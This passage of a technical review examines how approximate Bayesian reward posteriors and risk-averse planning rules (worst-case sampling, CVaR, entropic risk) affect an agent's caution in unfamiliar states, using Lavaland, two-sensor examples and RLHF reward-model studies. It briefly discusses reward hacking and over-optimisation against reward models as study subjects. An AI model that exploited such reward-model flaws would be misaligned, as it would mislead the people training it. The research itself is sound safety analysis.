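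Much of this gain may come from better features rather than better uncertainty estimates. On a set where the worse response was deliberately longer, the correlation between length and score fell from 0.49 to 0.12, which directly reduces the kind of mistake that ensemble members share.

Training language models against this reward model had mixed effects. One model improved from 44.9% to 52.4% on following instructions but fell from 72.5% to 60.7% on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. GPT-4.1 judged another model better than its original version in 50% of comparisons and worse in 22%. These results don't isolate the effect of uncertainty, because the original versions had not been trained against an ordinary reward model.

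*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) summarises earlier work in which Laplace posteriors reduced over-optimisation in best-of-n sampling. Selecting from a fixed set of responses is a milder test than training, because the language model cannot learn to produce responses that the reward model overrates.

### Process reward models and excessive pessimism

*Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (Qiao, Zhou and colleagues, October 2026) provides the clearest evidence on whether pessimism suppresses good answers. It studies process reward models, which score each step of a solution by the chance of reaching a correct answer from there. The reward models learn from other language models' attempts to finish partial solutions, so their scores will be too high if those language models are stronger than the one now solving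 the problem.

BayesianPRM attaches 20 scoring heads to one network. A second network learns from held-out data how much weight to give each head for a given partial solution. The method then multiplies each weight by exp(−score/0.05), which favours the heads with lower scores. If two heads start with equal weights and give 0.90 and 0.60, the combined score is 0.60, compared with a plain average of 0.75. If they give 0.90 and 0.85, it is 0.86, only slightly below the average. The reweighting cannot correct an overestimate that all 20 heads share.

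Qiao and colleagues tested the method on four sets of problems with images, mostly mathematical, and compared the scores with the success rate over 16 attempts. The average gap between predicted and actual success (the expected calibration error) was 0.186, compared with 0.257 for a standard process reward model. They also report the mean squared error (the Brier score) and the part of it due to overestimates. Subtracting the second from the first gives the part due to underestimates, which they don't discuss.

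| | Error from overestimates | Error from underestimates | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard process reward model | 0.1945 | 0.0145 | 0.2090 |
| BayesianPRM | 0.1476 | 0.0255 | 0.1731 |
| BayesianPRM, with labels from the model being tested | 0.1095 | 0.0136 | 0.1231 |

BayesianPRM made the scores more accurate overall, but the error from underestimates rose by about three quarters. This error rose on all four problem sets, and it doubled when a different language model solved the problems. The pessimistic correction probably caused this, since it can only lower scores. The correction was still worthwhile here because overestimates were much more common.

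The effect on final answers was smaller. When each method chose the best of 16 responses, accuracy was 55.0% for the standard model, 55.4% for a plain average of the 20 heads, and 56.5% for BayesianPRM. Removing BayesianPRM's pessimistic correction lowered its accuracy to 55.7%. Making the correction so strong that the lowest head nearly always decided the score gave 55.9%, which lost most of the correction's benefit. On one problem set, the mildest correction tested worked best. These differences are close to the variation between training runs, but they are consistent with the idea that the right amount of pessimism depends on how inflated the scores are.

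Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that the correction works in only one direction and that developers must set its strength by hand, and suggest that future methods should learn both.

The last row of the table suggests another remedy, which is to train the network that decides which heads to trust on attempts by the same language model that is solving the test problems. In that experiment, both kinds of error fell, and the calibration error dropped to 0.126. The better-matched data corrected scores that were too high without pushing as many others too low.

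## Which errors reach states the agent has never seen

Matching the training data to the test conditions works only if someone knows those conditions in advance. A reward posterior is most useful when no one does and the agent encounters something absent from training. Whether an approximation matters then depends on how the new situation differs from training. If a feature never appeared in training, almost no approximation changes the agent's belief about it. If two features always moved together in training but now vary separately, errors in Z(w) still do little harm, but a variational approximation can be badly wrong. Neither result fully holds when the agent uses raw observations or learned features.

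### A feature that never appeared

Suppose the test map has lava and the training map had none, so the lava feature is zero for every training trajectory. Write w_L for the weight on lava and w_R for the remaining weights. The reward of any training trajectory is then w_R·φ_R(ξ), and w_L drops out of the numerator of the likelihood. It also drops out of Z(w), which sums over the same trajectories. If the prior treats w_L as independent of the other weights, Bayes' rule gives

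P(w | D) = P(w_L) · P(w_R | D)

Training contains no lava, so the posterior for lava is the prior. This holds for every estimate of Z(w) built from training trajectories, because the estimate's error, however large, depends only on w_R. Sample-Z, MaxEnt-Z, averaging and maximising all use training features, and the exchange algorithm compares real choices with simulated ones that also contain no lava. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) proves the equivalent result for the first layer of a neural network.

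In the ten-route example, suppose the agent starts with even odds that lava has weight 0 or −4. After five safe routes, the probability of −4 is still 0.50, whether the agent computed Z exactly, estimated it from three draws or ignored it. The expected weight is therefore −2, so an expected-value planner will cross lava if doing so saves more than 2 units.

Caution about lava therefore depends on the prior, the planner and the number of posterior samples, M. If the prior gives the bad weight a probability of 10%, an expected-value planner crosses the lava to save 0.4. A worst-case planner avoids the lava if any of its samples has the bad weight, but the chance that none does is 35% with ten samples and 0.5% with 50.

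The result holds only if the feature is zero on the training routes. If the programmer records "free of lava" instead, the feature is 1 on every one of them. This constant usually cancels, but it doesn't if the agent ignores Z(w). One demonstration then raises the probability of aversion to lava from 0.50 to 0.98, as it did for hazards under the same coding, although the person has never seen lava either.

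The weights also have to be independent under the prior, and the common convention of giving w a length of one makes them dependent. If the agent becomes sure that the weight on grass is −0.9 or lower, the weight on lava must lie between −0.44 and 0.44, so an error about grass also causes an error about lava.

Errors about familiar features can also change whether the agent crosses lava, even if its beliefs about lava stay the same. Suppose the only way round the lava crosses the old hazard and is shorter by 0.5. After five safe routes, the hazard's expected penalty under the exact posterior is 3.87, so an expected-value planner goes through the lava at an expected penalty of 2.5. An agent that ignores Z(w) and counts hazards estimates the hazard's penalty at 2, so it crosses the hazard instead.

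An agent that keeps only the most probable weights has no uncertainty about lava. If the prior over the lava weight peaks at zero, so does the posterior, and the agent assigns lava a value of zero. An ensemble can fail in the same way when training penalises large weights, because every member's lava weight shrinks towards zero and the members agree. Without the penalty, Izmailov and colleagues note, such weights stay at their random starting values, so any disagreement comes from how the designer initialised the network.

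Izmailov and colleagues regard the remaining uncertainty as a problem, because they study image classifiers. In a set of handwritten digits, the corner pixels are always black, so a Bayesian network draws the weights on those pixels from the prior. If noise later lights up the pixels, the random weights disrupt the prediction. On clean photographs, a near-exact Bayesian network was more than 5 percentage points more accurate than a network with the single most probable weights. On heavily pixelated photographs, the Bayesian network was 44% accurate and the other network was 69% accurate.

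Their remedy is a prior with very little variance in directions that the training data never explored. This improved the classifiers, where noise in a corner pixel is irrelevant to the digit. But it would be a bad prior for a cautious agent, which would start out almost certain that lava doesn't matter, even though it may matter a lot to the person.

### Two sensors that used to agree

In Lavaland's reward-hacking condition, two sensors always gave the same readings in training but gave different readings for lava. In a smaller version, each sensor gives one reading, and the reward weights these readings by w₁ and w₂. When both sensors read x, the reward is (w₁ + w₂)x, so training gives evidence about the sum of the weights but not their difference.

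The difference between the two weights behaves like an absent feature. If the weights have independent Gaussian priors with equal variance, their sum and difference are independent, and the posterior for the difference equals its prior. This holds for any estimate of Z(w) that uses training trajectories and cancels constants. If only the first sensor responds to something new, the predicted reward depends on its weight, w₁. Since w₁ is half the sum plus half the difference, half of any error in the sum carries over to it.

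Say each weight has a prior variance of 1.9, which gives the sum and the difference a variance of 3.8 each. Suppose training reduces the variance of the sum to 0.2. Each weight then has variance (0.2 + 3.8)/4 = 1, and their covariance is (0.2 − 3.8)/4 = −0.9. Because both variances are 1, the correlation is also −0.9. If one weight is higher than expected, the other must be lower to keep the sum close to its expected value.

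Now the agent fits a factorised Gaussian, which treats the weights as independent. Margossian and Saul derive the best fit. Its means are correct, and the part of the KL divergence that depends on its variances is

½ · [(v₁p₁ − log v₁) + (v₂p₂ − log v₂)]

v₁ and v₂ are the fitted variances, and p₁ and p₂ are the diagonal entries of the inverse of the true covariance matrix. Setting the slope to zero gives v = 1/p. For two weights with unit variance and correlation ρ, p is 1/(1 − ρ²), so each fitted variance is 1 − ρ², which is 0.19 when ρ² = 0.81.

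The readings determine the variance of a state's reward. That variance sets the size of the penalty for a planner that subtracts two standard deviations from the average reward.

| Sensor readings | Exact variance | Fitted variance | Exact penalty | Fitted penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both +1, as in training | 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| One +1, the other 0 | 1.0 | 0.19 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| One +1, the other −1 | 3.8 | 0.38 | 3.9 | 1.2 |

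The agent is too cautious where the sensors agree and not cautious enough where they disagree. If a familiar place has an average reward of 1, this planner should value it at 0.1 but values it at −0.2, so the agent stays out. If a place with opposed readings has an average reward of 2, the planner should value it at −1.9 but values it at 0.8, so the agent goes in. An expected-value planner makes neither mistake, because the fitted means are right.

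In Lavaland, one sensor read lava as grass and the other read it as the target, so lava's reward combines one weight from each pair. If the grass and target pairs each have the covariances above and are independent of each other, the exact variance of the reward is 2 for lava, ten times that for familiar ground. The fitted variance is 0.38 for both, so it no longer indicates that lava is new.

More training evidence makes this worse. With ten times as much, the variance of the sum falls to about 0.02. The fitted variance for opposed sensors falls to about 0.04, but the correct variance is still 3.8 because training on matching readings can't show which sensor to trust.

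Adding sensors makes the agent more cautious in familiar states. With ten sensors that always agreed, and the same priors and strength of evidence, the reward of a familiar state has an exact variance of 0.21 but a fitted variance of 1.9.

A positive correlation reverses the results in the table. At +0.9 the fitted variances are again 0.19, but the exact variance is now 3.8 when both sensors read +1 and 0.2 when they oppose each other. The agent is too bold in the first case and too timid in the second. Such a correlation can arise when every training choice trades one feature for another, such as a metre of grass for a metre of dirt. The agent learns from these choices how much worse grass is than dirt, but not what walking a metre is worth. It is then too bold when a new map offers routes of different lengths. In both examples, the fit overstates uncertainty where training was informative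 and understates it where training wasn't.

A positive correlation can also come from the prior, for instance if the designer expects two similar hazards to be about equally bad. The errors then follow the prior and need not coincide with what is new to the agent.

### Why a different measure of fit doesn't help

Any factorised fit gives the same variance, v₁ + v₂, whether the sensors agree or oppose each other. The exact variances are 0.2 and 3.8, so no choice of v₁ and v₂ can match both.

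Changing the measure of fit moves the error from some states to others without removing it. Margossian and colleagues rank several measures by the variances they produce when the posterior and the fit are both Gaussian. In the two-sensor case, the lowest-ranked measure, which compares the slopes of the two log densities under the fit, gives each weight a variance of 0.10. The usual KL divergence gives 0.19, and reversing it gives 1, which is correct for each weight separately. Comparing slopes under the posterior instead gives 1.81. This last fit gives a variance of 3.6 for opposed sensors, which is nearly right, but it gives the same variance for familiar ground, where the correct value is 0.2.

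*Partially factorized variational inference for high-dimensional mixed models* (Goplerud, Papaspiliopoulos and Zanella, 2023) defines the uncertainty quantification fraction as the lowest ratio of fitted to exact variance over all weighted sums of the unknowns. When rewards are linear, the reward of any state is such a sum, so the fraction limits how far the fit can understate the agent's uncertainty about any state. For the two sensors it is 0.38/3.8, or 0.1.

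They also prove that, for Gaussian posteriors, a low fraction goes with slow convergence when the fitting algorithm updates one block of unknowns at a time. Slow convergence can therefore serve as a warning, though designers who fit neural networks by gradient descent can't rely on it. In the statistical models they study, the fraction falls as the data and the number of unknowns grow. Keeping some of the dependencies in the fit prevents this, and the computation required still grows only in proportion to the size of the problem.

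With two known sensors, the error is easy to fix. The agent can fit the sum and difference of w₁ and w₂ instead of w₁ and w₂ themselves. The sum and difference are independent in the posterior, so a factorised fit is exact. More generally, a designer with linear features could choose which combinations of features to fit based on how the features varied in training.

### Novelty inside raw observations

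In Lavaland's latent-terrain conditions, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described lava by the same 50 raw measurements as dirt and grass, so the robot had no separate lava feature that could be missing from training. If the reward is linear, we can split lava's measurements into a part that resembles variation seen in training and a part that doesn't. Errors in Z(w) affect only the first part's contribution to the inferred reward. For the second part's contribution, the exact posterior is the same as the prior, provided the weights have independent Gaussian priors of equal variance.

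A factorised fit can distort both parts. Suppose training reduces the variance in three of the 50 directions in weight space to 1% of its prior value, and that these three directions involve all the measurements equally. The fitted variance of every weight is then 1/(1 + 99 × 3/50), or 14%, of its prior variance. The fit therefore has only 14% of the correct variance in the other 47 directions, about which the agent has learned nothing. If lava had a separate indicator, the fit would give the lava weight exactly the right variance.

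Learned features add the problem of feature collapse, discussed earlier with Bayesian reward extrapolation. If a network gives lava and dirt the same features, better inference over the final layer won't help the agent distinguish them.

*A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues, 2026) tested a partial remedy, spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer can stretch its input and in practice helps preserve distances between inputs. Spectral normalisation raised the correlation between estimated and correct uncertainty by 0.10 to 0.11 for four methods that read uncertainty from a single network's features. It made no difference for ensembles or dropout, where the uncertainty comes from disagreement between networks.

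### Neural networks away from their data

Most of the evidence on learned features comes from networks that predict numbers or labels rather than rewards. It is relevant because a reward model is also a network fitted to limited data, but the evidence doesn't show how a planner would behave.

*On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Foong, Burt and colleagues, 2019) proves that the two-sensor problem has a counterpart in networks with one hidden layer. When a factorised Gaussian is fitted to two clusters of data, the variance at some points in the gap between them can't exceed the sum of the variances at the gap's two ends. With dropout that isn't applied to the inputs, it can't exceed the larger of the two. So if the variance is low at both clusters, it must be nearly as low at those points between them.

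The cause is the same as with the sensors. In the exact posterior, uncertain weights can offset each other at the data but not elsewhere. In a factorised fit, the output weights vary independently, so predictions at the data can have low uncertainty only if the weights themselves do. Foong and colleagues checked the exact posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow but accurate sampler, and found that its uncertainty did increase in the gap.

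The theorem does not apply to deeper networks. With two hidden layers, a factorised fit can in principle match any pattern of means and variances, but Foong and colleagues found that the usual training often failed to produce a good fit.

*'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) adds that the standard benchmark splits do not test for this problem. It also finds that an old method, a Laplace approximation applied to a linearised network, does far better than a factorised fit.

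Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, found the same flatness in dropout's uncertainty estimates. They trained networks on data from a curve, with a gap in the middle. A sampled Bayesian network and a Gaussian process, which puts a probability distribution directly over functions, both became less certain in the gap and beyond the ends of the data, while the dropout network's uncertainty stayed roughly constant. Combining dropout networks with different random starts recovered some of the missing rise in uncertainty.

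An uncertainty estimate that barely changes between inputs can also be too wide overall. *Accelerating Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that variational uncertainties tended to be larger than the sampler's and often failed to grow where data were sparse. Studies commonly find that these approximations don't separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones well enough, though only some find them too narrow on average.

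Tests on familiar data can miss errors that appear in unfamiliar states. In a small classification task in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026), a factorised fit and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo had almost identical prediction errors, with Brier scores of 0.049 and 0.047, on test points from the same distribution as the full task. In a separate regression task, a Gaussian process, a factorised Bayesian network, an ensemble and a calibrated prediction interval all had nearly the right coverage within the range of the training data, but none was reliable once the test included points outside that range.

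A Gaussian process posterior can be exact for its stated prior and still miss the true curve. Poor coverage far from the data may therefore come from the prior, in which case a better approximation would not fix it.

Wizgall and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by taking the inputs of 13 real datasets and drawing the outputs from known priors. They then compared 17 methods with the resulting reference posteriors. The rank correlation between a method's estimates and the correct uncertainty about the underlying function ranged from 0.16 to 0.69.

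They also tested whether detecting unfamiliar inputs can substitute for comparing methods against the reference posteriors. Methods trained on white wines had to use their uncertainty to recognise red wines. The resulting ranking closely matched the ranking against the reference posteriors when the red wines were far from the training data, but the two rankings no longer agreed when the researchers compared only wines at matching distances. Ensembles then did best but scored only 0.67, where 0.5 is chance. A classifier trained to tell the wines apart scored 0.95, so the measurements did contain enough information to distinguish them.

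This second comparison resembles the example of the two sensors, since each measurement may look ordinary while the combination is new. An agent that passes a test with obviously strange inputs could still miss such a combination.

### Testing coverage on novel states

Researchers could settle the matter by measuring coverage of the reward on novel states for both the agent's posterior and a reference posterior. They would train an agent without some terrain or combination of readings, then count how often each posterior's 90% intervals contain the true reward there. Because choices determine only differences in reward, researchers should measure each reward relative to a fixed familiar state.

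Coverage would also need to be reported separately for familiar and novel states. In the two-sensor example, the factorised fit's 90% intervals contain the true reward 98% of the time when the sensors agree and 40% of the time when they oppose each other. If one test state in ten has opposed readings, the pooled coverage is 92%, which looks adequate for a 90% interval.

The reference posterior is necessary because an agent that just reports the prior can have perfect coverage, as in the gridworld tests of QVIRL. Comparing its intervals with the reference would show that they are far too wide in states the agent has seen. In states it has never seen, the same comparison would show whether an interval missed the true value because of the approximation or because of the prior.

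Bajgar and colleagues' 100 gridworlds and reference sampler provide most of what this test requires, but their coverage figures pool the squares the expert visited with those it didn't. They also recommend fitting QVIRL on states outside the demonstrations, because it is trained only on the states it is given. Running the test with and without those added states would show how much of the agent's uncertainty about states outside the demonstrations depends on including them in the fit.

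## How the planning rule magnifies or hides errors

An error in the posterior changes what the agent does only if the planning rule depends on the part that is wrong. In the ten-route example, ignoring Z(w) could lower the probability of "averse" from 0.66 to 0.50 and make an expected-value planner wrongly cross at s = 2.4. A worst-case planner with 20 samples detours at either probability, because it is almost certain to draw at least one averse sample.

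Now suppose the person has driven across the hazard, so the exact probability of an averse reward is 0.03. Twenty samples will include at least one averse reward about half the time. If an approximation gives 0.23 instead, as the log-of-the-average objective did, they will include at least one more than 99% of the time. Worst-case planning therefore hides errors about fairly likely rewards and magnifies errors about unlikely ones.

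### The worst step or the worst trajectory

Before their main experiment in Lavaland, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared two ways of planning for the worst case. The planner can add up a trajectory's reward under each sampled w and keep the lowest total:

minᵢ [wᵢ·φ(ξ)]

Or it can take the lowest reward separately at each time step, where φₜ is the features at step t, and add these up:

Σ minᵢ [wᵢ·φₜ], summed over the steps t

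The per-step rule was substantially more robust than the per-trajectory rule, and this choice mattered more than anything else varied in the planner. The suspected reason was approximate inference. The per-step rule needs a sample that assigns low reward to each type of terrain, but a different sample can do this for each type, whereas the per-trajectory rule needs a single sample that assigns low reward to all of them.

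Suppose a shortcut crosses three new terrains and saves 10 units. Each terrain is worth either 0 or −4, and a fifth of posterior samples, independently for each terrain, assign it −4. If all three are worth −4, the shortcut loses 2 units overall. With M = 20 samples, the per-trajectory planner detours only if a single sample assigns −4 to all three terrains, which happens 15% of the time. The per-step planner detours if each terrain gets −4 in at least one sample, even if the samples differ, which happens 97% of the time. The per-trajectory planner would need about 420 samples to detour as often.

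This error comes from using only 20 samples, not from the estimate of Z(w), since it could occur even if the samples came from the exact posterior. Having so few samples was probably less of a problem in Lavaland, which had only one new terrain, unless the sampled rewards for grass and dirt also varied a lot.

Another possible explanation is that the per-step rule is more conservative even with the exact posterior and unlimited samples. The sum of each step's lowest reward can never exceed the trajectory's lowest total reward, and it is often well below it. Suppose the demonstrations show that one of two terrains is worth −4 but not which one. A shortcut across both loses 4 under every sample, so it is worth taking if it saves 5. The per-step planner counts a loss of 8, as if both terrains were bad, and detours. A comparison that counts only contact with lava would favor this extra conservatism,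 so it can't separate the two explanations. Repeating it with more samples would help, because the per-trajectory rule should catch up if too few samples were the cause.

The same example shows how a planning rule can hide an error. A factorised fit loses the information that only one of the terrains is bad, so both are bad in about a quarter of its samples. This makes the per-trajectory planner over-cautious, and it takes the detour. The per-step planner already took the detour without this error, so its behaviour doesn't change.

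Researchers who study planning with uncertain dynamics call the per-step assumption rectangularity. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes it as, in some sense, the weakest assumption that keeps such problems well behaved. However, it allows the worst case to occur everywhere at once, which *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty* (2024) describes as rare in practice. In *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* (2012), Mannor, Mebel and Xu limit how many states can deviate from their expected values. If at most two terrains can be bad, the three-terrain shortcut scores 10 − 8 = 2 and the agent takes it.

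Such limits can make planning very hard in general. But Brown and colleagues show that when only the reward is uncertain and the planner has a finite set of samples, it can optimise whole-trajectory CVaR with a linear program, without assuming rectangularity. The designer therefore doesn't have to accept the extra conservatism of the per-step rule to keep planning tractable.

### More samples, more caution

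The lowest of 1,000 samples is usually lower than the lowest of ten. A worst-case planner therefore becomes more cautious when the designer gives it more computing time to draw samples, even if the posterior stays the same. The table shows the average result when the reward has a standard normal posterior.

| Samples, M | Lowest sample | Average of the lowest 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −1.54 | −1.54 |
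| 100 | −2.51 | −1.73 |
| 1,000 | −3.24 | −1.75 |

If crossing an unfamiliar square saves 2 units, a planner that uses these averages crosses when it draws ten samples and detours when it draws 100. A normal distribution has no lower bound, so with enough samples the planner would refuse any uncertain square, whatever the gain. Comparing a worst-case planner with the same planner using the exact posterior is therefore of little use unless both draw the same number of samples, M.

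The sampled estimate of CVaR converges as the number of samples grows because CVaR averages over a fixed fraction of cases. With few samples, the estimate is too optimistic on average, since ten draws often miss the worst part of the tail. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes both the bias and the convergence. However, the estimate converges to the CVaR of the agent's posterior, even if that posterior is inaccurate, so more samples would not have fixed QVIRL's tails, for instance.

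Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Be Cautious*, measured the downside of a stricter planning rule. Their agents learned the rewards for labelling handwritten digits and could also ask for help, which earned a small reward. An ensemble of 2,000 neural networks represented their beliefs about the rewards. The planner drew a set of these networks and optimised for the worst few. If the set grows and the worst few remain a fixed fraction of it, this rule approaches CVaR.

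When shown pictures of clothing one at a time, the worst-of-20 planner asked for help 89% of the time, while single networks did so less than 2% of the time. But the strict rule also meant that the agents labelled fewer familiar digits correctly. In a harder version of the task, with help available, a planner that used the average labelled 99% of them correctly, compared with 91% for worst-of-10 and 84% for worst-of-20.

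Liampas compared planners that use each state's lowest reward across 10 or 100 samples with planners that subtract a multiple of the variance from the average reward. Subtracting the variance with a multiplier of 1 gave the best combination of low regret and low variance. A multiplier of 100 did worse, so the strength of the penalty mattered as well as its form.

### Rewards need a reference point

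A worst-case planner has to measure each sample's rewards from some reference value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use two actions to illustrate what goes wrong without one. If the programmer shifts the features so that the second action's features are all zero, the planner picks the second action unless the first has a higher reward in every sample.

The ten-route agent has the same problem on its new map. Suppose s = 3 and the detour is worth 0. Crossing is then worth 3 or −1, so its worst case is −1 and the agent detours. If the programmer instead sets crossing to 0, the detour is worth −3 or 1, so its worst case is −3 and the agent crosses. The posterior and the planning rule are the same in both cases. An expected-value planner would cross either way.

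Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points, subtracting the value of each from every sample's rewards:

- **The initial state.** Staying put then has the same value under every sample, so the agent tends not to move when it is very unsure.
- **Average features from training.** The agent falls back on behaviour similar to what the designer saw.
- **The log of the normaliser over trajectories.** A trajectory's score becomes its log-probability, so the planner prefers trajectories that compare well with the alternatives under every sample.

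The training features worked best. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attributed this to the similarity between the training and test maps, which meant a familiar kind of route was usually still available. They expected the right choice to depend on the situation.

The third option uses the normaliser again after inference. Errors in the normaliser matter less there, because a 10% error shifts a sample's score by only about 0.1, whereas in the posterior the error compounds with every demonstration.

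*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) also gives a theoretical reason to measure reward relative to a familiar reference point. Its example has two actions with features (1, 1) and (1, 0). Comparing them gives evidence about the second weight but none about the first, which adds the same amount to both rewards. A planner that penalises uncertainty in the first action's absolute reward can therefore apply an arbitrarily large penalty that no number of comparisons will reduce. Subtracting the second action's features from the first's leaves (0, 1), which the comparisons do cover. As a rule of thumb, the paper suggests subtracting the most common feature vector in the data.

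They also make a strong case for pessimism when the data cover good behaviour well. They prove that, in a problem with four actions, an agent relying on the single best-fitting reward loses at least 0.1 on average however many comparisons it sees, while a pessimistic agent's loss shrinks towards zero as it sees more. The guarantee doesn't extend to good options that the data barely cover, which are the ones a cautious agent is most likely to miss.

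Brown and colleagues show how much the reference can matter even when the posterior is fixed. In their gridworld, a demonstrator walked only on white squares and avoided red ones. The agent drew 2,000 posterior samples and planned for the worst 5% of cases. Without a reference, this caution led it to take a shortcut through a red square, because some samples also gave white squares negative rewards and a short route limited the total penalty. When the agent measured rewards relative to the demonstrator's, the same caution led it to avoid red completely.

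*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains a reward model to fit the human comparisons while giving a best-of-n policy as little advantage as possible over a reference policy. The paper argues that developers can then optimise the language model without further safeguards against reward hacking. That claim seems too strong if every reward model that fits the comparisons shares the same mistake.

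### Between the average and the worst case

Hahami and colleagues, writing in June 2026, derive a rule that includes several of these planners as special cases. Let P be the agent's distribution over the reward r of some option. An adversary may replace P with a worse distribution Q, but pays a cost for moving away from P:

score = minimum over Q of [average of r under Q + τ · KL(Q ‖ P)]

A high τ makes the adversary weak. Setting the slope of this expression to zero, while keeping Q's total probability at one, gives the adversary's best choice:

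Q(r) ∝ P(r) · exp(−r/τ)

The adversary therefore moves probability towards low rewards. Substituting this Q back in makes the average-reward terms cancel, which leaves

score = −τ · log(average of exp(−r/τ) under P)

This is the entropic risk measure, long used in finance. The score approaches the mean as τ grows, and approaches the lowest reward P allows (or the lowest sample, if P is a set of samples) as τ falls to zero. If P is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the score is exactly the mean minus a variance penalty, μ − σ²/(2τ).

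For other distributions the variance penalty is an approximation, and it can be a bad one at low τ. The table uses the ten-route agent after one safe demonstration, when crossing at s = 3 is worth −1 with probability 0.66 and 3 otherwise.

| τ | Entropic score | Variance penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| 2 | −0.31 | −0.54 |
| 1 | −0.60 | −1.44 |
| 0.5 | −0.79 | −3.23 |

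At τ = 1, the variance penalty already gives crossing a lower score than either hypothesis does. This can make the agent choose an action that is worse under both hypotheses. If crossing saves 5 units, it is worth 5 under one hypothesis and 1 under the other, so it beats the detour under both. At τ = 0.5, the entropic score for crossing is 1.21 and the agent crosses, but the variance penalty gives a score of −1.23 and the agent detours.

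Hahami and colleagues show the same failure with an ensemble of ten reward models, two of which flag a suspect response. They still recommend the variance penalty as a default for small ensembles, because five or ten models give very little information about the distribution's shape beyond its mean and variance.

Tuning the size of the variance penalty, as designers usually do, can hide a posterior that is too narrow everywhere. If every standard deviation is half the right size, the penalty is a quarter of the right size, and multiplying the coefficient by four corrects it. Hahami and colleagues suspect that tuning may have done this in practice. They propose setting the coefficient from the strength of the penalty that keeps the language model close to its original version, instead of tuning it, which would make good calibration essential. The factorised fit to two sensors overstated uncertainty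 in familiar places and understated it in new ones, and neither approach can repair that.

### Samples that miss the danger

With a finite sample, the entropic score is too high on average, which makes it optimistic. The logarithm is concave, so the log of a noisy average tends to be below the log of the true average, and the score takes the negative of that log.

Suppose lava is worth −4 with probability 10% and 0 otherwise, and τ is 1. The exact score is −1.85. The average estimate is −1.06 with five samples, −1.40 with ten and −1.82 with 100. In the 35% of cases where all ten samples miss the bad reward, lava scores zero and looks safe.

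Sadana, Delage and Georghiou (2024), in *Mitigating optimistic bias in entropic risk estimation and optimization*, found this bias in a simulated insurance problem. The more risk-averse the insurer, the more it underestimated its risk, and the error was still substantial with 500 samples. So lowering τ to make the planner more cautious also makes its estimates less reliable. Sadana and colleagues propose fitting a distribution to the samples, simulating from it to estimate the bias, and subtracting that estimate. An ordinary maximum-likelihood fit didn't correct enough of the bias, so they used fitting methods that emphasize the tail.

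Planning adds a second bias, called the optimizer's curse. The planner picks the option that looks best, and an option may look best because its samples happened to miss the danger. Suppose the agent can choose among ten equally good shortcuts, each crossing a different unfamiliar terrain with an independent 10% chance of being dangerous. With ten samples, there is a 99% chance that at least one shortcut looks safe in every sample. A worst-case planner will choose it too, so having more options makes both planners less cautious.

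The entropic rule is also very sensitive to the shape of the tail. The reward of the earlier square had a long exponential tail of bad values, with mean −3 and standard deviation 3. For any τ of 3 or less, its exact entropic score is minus infinity, so the agent should never enter. A bell curve with the same mean and variance scores −4.5 at τ = 3, so an agent using it will enter if the square saves 5 units. With CVaR at 10%, the same substitution changed the score only from −9.9 to −8.3. Hahami and colleagues suggest CVaR when tails are heavy, although *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) notes that the entropic measure is easier to optimise by gradient methods because it is smooth everywhere.

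### Caution without enough knowledge

Even a very strict planner can fail to be cautious if the agent doesn't know which option is safe. Mohammedalamen and colleagues repeated their digit experiment with some noise in the rewards and only 1% of the training images. Stricter planning no longer made the agent ask for help more often with unfamiliar images. The networks had seen too little data to learn that asking for help always gave about the same reward, so their predictions for that option varied too.

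The strict rule, worst-of-20 planning, was still less accurate on familiar digits shown one at a time. It labelled 87% correctly, compared with 96% for the planner that used the average. With 10% of the images, stricter planning again increased requests for help, and by more than with the full set.

This is the clearest evidence that a cautious rule can't make up for a poor belief. The networks were only an informal substitute for a posterior, though, and an exact posterior would also have been wider with less data. The experiment included no exact posterior for comparison, so it can't show how much of the failure came from approximation.

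### Counting harms and missed benefits

To settle whether cautious planning protects against approximation error, researchers would have to run the same planner on exact and approximate posteriors, then count how often the agent enters something harmful and how often it passes up something good. Lavaland's measure covered only harm. Bajgar and colleagues ran the same planners on different posteriors, but reported returns, which combine the two. Liampas reported regret and variance separately, but varied the planner rather than the approximation. He also calculated the variance from the agent's own posterior, so an overconfident agent would do well on that measure however many hazards it entered.

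The test maps would need unfamiliar terrain that is sometimes lava and sometimes gold. The number of samples and the reference point would have to stay fixed, since changing either can alter the agent's caution even if the posterior stays the same. Each comparison would also need many repetitions because the samples are random. With ten samples each and a 10% chance that lava is bad, two worst-case planners could both draw from the exact posterior, and 45% of the time lava would look safe in one planner's samples but not in the other's.

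If the agent caused more harm with the approximate posterior, that would show under-caution, and if it missed more benefits, that would show over-caution. If both increased, the agent would be cautious in the wrong places, as QVIRL's CVaR results suggest. The agent should receive the terrain data as raw measurements or as readings from sensors that used to agree, so that approximation errors can affect its beliefs about the terrain.
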